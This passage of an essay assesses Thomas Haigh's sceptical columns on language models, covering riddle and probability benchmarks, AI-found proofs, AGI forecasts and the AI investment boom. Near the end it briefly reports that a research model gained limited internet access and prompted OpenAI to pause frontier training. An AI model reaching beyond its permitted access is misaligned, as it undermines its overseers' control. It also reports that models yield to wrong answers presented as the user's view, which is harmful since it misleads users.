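Researchers have since run larger versions of the test, including one with human participants. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) paired 30 popular riddles with near-copies that had no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so Friday is just the day he arrived.

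Nine LLMs got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version. This is close to a direct test of Haigh's explanation, and the result supports it.

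*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a reversed Monty Hall problem. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but you want a particular sheep that is worth a fortune. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors and reveals the ordinary sheep.

This time staying is the better choice, though several models still answered "switch". Your door can't hide the ordinary sheep, because the host has just shown it behind another. If your door hides the valuable sheep, he was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he could have shown either sheep and would have picked the ordinary one only half the time. Your door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so staying wins 2/3 of the time.

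That puzzle was one of 20 that the researchers published with worked solutions in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026). They tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning, four times on each problem. The models averaged 0.59 on these problems and 0.96 on 50 ordinary textbook exercises. So the weakness Haigh found was real, and some models still had it in mid-2026.

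"Just faking it" is too strong, however. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning switched on, scored 0.84 on problems that the researchers had chosen to mislead people and reworded to prevent recall. Time to reason also made a large difference in an earlier test, *PHANTOM RECALL*, for which Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of them, while GPT-4o, which answers straight away, solved 29.5%. Fascendini and colleagues did not use extended reasoning with any model, so their figures probably understate what some of the nine models can do.

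Tests of this kind can also exaggerate how common the failures are. People writing the "unpuzzles" for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were instructed to edit a well-known puzzle until it was trivial, then check that large models still gave the old solution. A collection made this way proves that the problem exists, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would run into it.

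The results also go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles they attempted on each of several hard benchmarks. In October GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a sample of 50 extremely difficult sudokus and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%, though each solved only 26% of the hard mazes. A new sudoku has no well-known answer that a model could have memorised. Two of the April models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the nine that attempted the riddles, so the riddle scores come from a generation of models that newer ones have surpassed.

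### New ideas

Haigh's worst prediction was that choosing one word at a time, which he said makes LLMs sound human, would hinder them from producing new ideas and insights. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude was far ahead of him near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

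A month earlier OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that, according to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof introduces a completely new construction. Neither proof could be a skilful pastiche of one in the training data, because nobody had written one before.

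Haigh did leave room for an exception. In the same column he observed that chatbots were rapidly becoming user interfaces for systems that work by completely different methods, and said that ChatGPT was supposed to solve mathematical problems by using a separate engine. This described ChatGPT's link to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does symbolic calculation, well. ChatGPT turned the user's question into a query, Wolfram Alpha worked out the answer, and ChatGPT put the result into a sentence.

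Lean, by contrast, mainly rejects steps that do not follow. It can fill in some routine steps, but the proof has to come from elsewhere. Haigh's remark therefore helps explain why we can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not explain where the ideas came from. In the 1950s the Logic Theorist searched for proofs by following explicit rules. Now a neural network does the searching, and a program that follows explicit rules checks its work.

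A better defence of Haigh is that training has changed. Developers still train models to imitate text, but they now also reward them for correct answers, which encourages departures from what people usually write. But the models still produce their output piece by piece, so Haigh was wrong to think that working this way was itself an obstacle to new ideas.

### Invented facts and web search

Haigh also wrote that, for anyone who cares about accuracy, checking ChatGPT's output is far more work than writing an answer from the same sources. This is plainly false for a proof in Lean, since a computer does the checking. Legal briefs have no equivalent automated check. A lawyer can quickly find out whether a cited case exists, but still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

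Many chatbots can now search the web, so a user who expects one to look things up is much less naive than Schwartz was. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubted that this would solve the problem. They argued that a model connected to a search engine or database would use what it found to make its text more convincing, rather than to convey the information accurately.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test that uses riddles from many cultures, gives them a little support. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, possibly because it reinforced familiar associations between keywords. Several models answered a Swahili riddle about the home of the "Lunatic Express" with the Uganda Railway, which is the train itself. But the obvious association leads to wrong answers in riddles, whereas a search for a court case depends on it. A count of the citations that current models invent with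 search switched on would be much better evidence.

Asking a chatbot to confirm its own work, as Schwartz did, still looks like a bad idea. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to the prompt and presented it as the user's opinion, every model they tested did worse. The wrong answer alone lowered scores by 11% on average, and adding another model's reasoning for it increased the drop to 34%. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

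## Forecasts of general intelligence and the investment boom

In his February 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh doubts that chatbots will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal their makers name. AGI is a hoped-for system that matches or exceeds people across all or most intellectual work. Haigh writes that Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that general-purpose superhuman intelligence would arrive within a decade, and that today's technology leaders are even more confident. By his account, in 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within four or five years, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, expected it within one or two.

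### What Simon, Musk and Altman said

In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the economist Langlois (2002) quotes two forecasts from Simon's essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Simon expected that people would be technically capable of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in the "very near future", which he put at "much less than twenty-five years". He expected machines to duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information even sooner, writing that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". Those periods ended in 1985 and 1970, and neither forecast came true.

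Haigh's paraphrase is stronger than either quotation. Simon predicted that computers would match the brain at problem solving within a decade, not that they would surpass it, and he thought eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace. He also distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected firms to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because the computers' advantage was greater in arithmetic. Langlois thinks this part of the essay has held up remarkably well.

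Haigh quotes Simon more exactly in his December 2023 column, but the exact wording doesn't make the forecasts look any better. According to Langlois, Simon still defended his predictions in 1994, when he told an interviewer that all of them had come true except the one about a computer beating the world chess champion, and that he had been wrong about that date by only a factor of four.

Musk made his forecast in April 2024, in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that when asked about AGI, which he took to mean AI "smarter than the smartest human", he answered "probably next year, within two years". According to Fortune (2024), he said that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and than every human on earth within five years. Fortune also noted that he had once promised flights to Mars by 2024.

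In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was "possible" in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. Altman then said five years in an interview that Windows Central reported. That is the closest match to Haigh's "four or five years", but Altman was talking about AGI, which need not be superhuman. Haigh also says that Musk was responding to Altman, but Musk spoke first, so he could only have been responding to an earlier remark.

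In early 2025, according to TIME, Altman expected AGI to arrive while President Trump was in office but called AGI "a very sloppy term". Late that year he said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports this alongside Musk's June 2026 prediction that money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future".

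| Forecast | What it promised | Implied deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines that match the brain at problem solving | 1970 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | The ability to replace people in any role in an organisation | Before 1985 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Deadline passed |
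| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than every human on earth | April 2029 | Open |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2038 | Open |
| Altman, late 2024 | AGI | About 2029 | Open |
| Altman, late 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | Arguably met |

The last row shows how much depends on wording. In the same interview, Altman said AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that unaided humans could not within "another couple of years", and that he would start to call this superintelligence. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to that standard, although a mathematician guided the work.

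### AGI and the singularity

Haigh uses "AGI" and "superhuman intelligence" interchangeably because he thinks their promoters do. In his account, AGI revives the field's early dream of a humanlike mind, which most AI researchers had quietly dropped. Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, popularised the term. Haigh ties it to the "technological singularity", an idea that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge set out in 1993. Vinge argued that once a machine equals human intelligence, it will design a more powerful successor, which will design another. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor turned popular writer, presented the singularity as the fulfilment of human destiny.

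All this sounds like religion to Haigh. He quotes the journalist John Herrman, who compared the factions at OpenAI to denominations within one church. He also cites Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who considers AGI a meaningless concept and says large language models are "not a path toward human-level intelligence".

The comparison with a church may describe the believers well, but Vinge's argument depends on whether machines can improve the design of machines, and how fast, rather than on faith. Haigh discusses neither question. The latest date in Vinge's forecast is also still four years away.

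### What Simon's failure tells us

Haigh's comparison of Altman with Simon has little point unless it means that Altman must be wrong because Simon was, though Haigh never quite says so. His own history gives reason to distrust that inference. Simon based his forecast on symbolic programs, and Haigh insists that today's neural networks work on entirely different principles. The failure of hand-written rules is therefore weak evidence about how far a system can get by training on data.

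The other reason is in Haigh's December 2023 column, also in Communications of the ACM. He says computer scientists of Simon's day also made overconfident predictions about graphics, databases, scientific computing and communication by computer, which "were eventually met and surpassed". He treats AI as the exception. But if forecasts that came true also set dates that were too early, a missed date is weak evidence that the predicted technology will never arrive.

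Past forecasts may be more useful for estimating delays. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts 239 public promises about AI with a target year. About 10% came true on time, and the rest had already taken a median of 3.7 times as long as promised. The article reposts an analysis from a social media account, and its count could easily favour notorious failures, since 95 of the promises were about self-driving cars. Taken at face value, the ratio would extend Altman's five years to more than eighteen, into the 2040s.

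A panel of forecasters gave dates only slightly later than that. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records of prediction. Beating professionals in every such occupation is nearly as demanding a standard as Simon's "any and all human functions". The panel answered in April and May, before the proofs of the autumn.

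The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to this use of history in *Against historic normalization*. He says that people who feel uncertain turn to history and come back with a story whose unstated ending is reassuring. Haigh's story has such an ending, because the earlier AI booms fizzled. This doesn't make it false, but it is a good reason to look at what current systems can do.

On one measure, the Remote Labor Index, AI agents have improved very fast. The index measures how often they complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored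 about 21%.

Epoch AI, a research group, was much less impressed when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research, the models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble identifying the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

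A client ordering a one-off piece of work probably demands less than an employer, which may explain part of the gap between the two results. No current system can replace people in "any and all" functions, so Simon's broader forecast remains unfulfilled 41 years after its deadline. Musk's forecast also failed, if "smarter than the smartest human" means better at everything the smartest human can do. But Haigh describes nothing in the 1970s or 1980s like the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which makes his analogy with Simon much weaker than it seemed when he drew it.

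### The extinction statement as critihype

In 2023 hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Haigh calls this "critihype", the science studies scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and so helps to spread them. Haigh argues that an industry that says its products might kill everyone is also saying that nothing matters more than its products. He also cites Oscar Wilde's remark that being talked about is better than not being talked about.

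One reply is that some signatories had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, was a university professor. This addresses the suspicion about motives but not the whole charge, because sincere people can also spread inflated claims.

The more serious problem is that Haigh assumes what he needs to prove when he calls a warning "critihype". The term fits only if the claims behind the warning are inflated, and they wouldn't be if advanced AI really could cause a catastrophe. Haigh would have to show that the danger is unreal, but the column offers only his general doubts about language models.

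OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is also hard to explain as publicity. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Signing a statement takes little effort, whereas stopping this work for eleven days risks losing ground to Anthropic and Google. The pause was a response to an actual security failure, and OpenAI then removed live internet access from its frontier training, though a cynic could say that the pause also advertised how powerful the models were. This suggests that the company's concern about control is more than rhetoric, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

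### What Haigh worries about instead

Haigh writes that he worries about AI because of the companies behind it, not because he expects "to be murdered by a superintelligent machine". Modern AI depends on the cloud platforms and data collections of big technology firms, so he thinks it inherits everything people already disliked about them, including the groupthink that led Facebook, Microsoft and Apple all to bet on virtual reality. He also mentions AI's energy use at a time of climate change. Putting language models into search engines scares him as well, because Google's model had told users that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president.

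Haigh's main complaint is that "a handful of spectacularly wealthy and deeply strange men" make decisions for everybody else. He ends by wondering whether his real worry is Elon Musk rather than AI.

Most of these fears get worse if AI succeeds, and none of them depends on it being a disappointment. Altman agrees with Haigh about power, at least. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the road to AGI "should be a giant power struggle" (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). Musk has since become a trillionaire, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Altman has also described an 800-acre data centre complex in Texas, which bears on Haigh's worry about energy, as a small fraction of what OpenAI is building. Haigh's worries have therefore held up better than his doubts about the technology.

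### Whether investors always lose

Haigh's most categorical forecast is that "investors will surely be disappointed" even if generative AI lives up to the hype, because investors in the hottest areas "always are". Railroads transformed the United States in the later nineteenth century, but excited European investors paid for far too much track. J.P. Morgan then made his fortune by cheaply consolidating the struggling lines. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Haigh points out that by 2025 its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it no longer ranked in the top 50.

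A company's rank can fall just because others grow faster, so its share price is better evidence. Cisco's fell by more than 80% in the two and a half years after its peak. Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a history of the crash of 1873, says in Fortune (2026) that the railroad parallel is the one that keeps him up at night.

Haigh is right that booms like this one usually end in a bust, but two famous disasters can't show that they always do. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises a study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had booms that required a physical buildout, as AI does with data centres. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

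Investors can also make money from a bubble if they buy early or late enough. Morgan, for example, was an investor who profited from the bust. Quinn (2021) calculates that anyone who bought shares in Netscape, an early web browser company, at the first day's closing price earned 35% a year until AOL took the company over in 1999. The *Financial Times* had accused buyers of the shares in 1995 of having "abandoned reality".

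A bubble that loses investors money may still benefit everyone else. *The Bubble Triangle* cites the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several useful technologies would not have been developed without bubbles to fund them. The economist Morck similarly argues that companies normally spend too little on innovation and that a mania can make up some of the shortfall, even though individuals lose money in the crash.

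Haigh gives two more recent examples of AI that disappointed its backers, Amazon's Alexa and driverless cars. Alexa did lose Amazon a great deal of money, but the company relaunched it with a language model in the same month as his column, so its outcome was not yet settled. His statement that truly autonomous cars "remain elusive" was already doubtful, because Waymo, a sister company of Google, was by then selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its cars kept to areas it had prepared for, which may be why Haigh did not count them. The promises were certainly late, and 虎嗅网 finds that only six of the 95 promises about self-driving came true.

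The same article reports that when one kind of AI disappoints, investors tend to move to another. For example, funding for computer vision fell by 67%, but private investment in AI overall had no lasting collapse. This is good evidence for Haigh's idea that the AI brand lasts longer than the products sold under it.

### The market in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. That loss is less than half the median fall in the busts Warren and Gildea studied. Those falls took up to three years, so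 it is much too early to say whether Haigh was right.

Warren and Gildea see AI as similar to past busts in that investors can buy into companies that work only on AI, and outsiders are financing much of the construction, often with debt. But so far AI companies have not built ahead of paying demand, as earlier builders did. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its present level, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years.

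Haigh wrote that "faith" in AGI, rather than proven savings or productivity growth, was driving the investment. That now looks wrong for the data centres already running, since customers are paying for them. It better describes the next round of investment, which makes sense only if demand keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

Haigh's claims about productivity are better supported. Jason Furman (November 2026), an economist at Harvard, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. The first figure is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Neither figure measures whether AI makes workers more productive, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".
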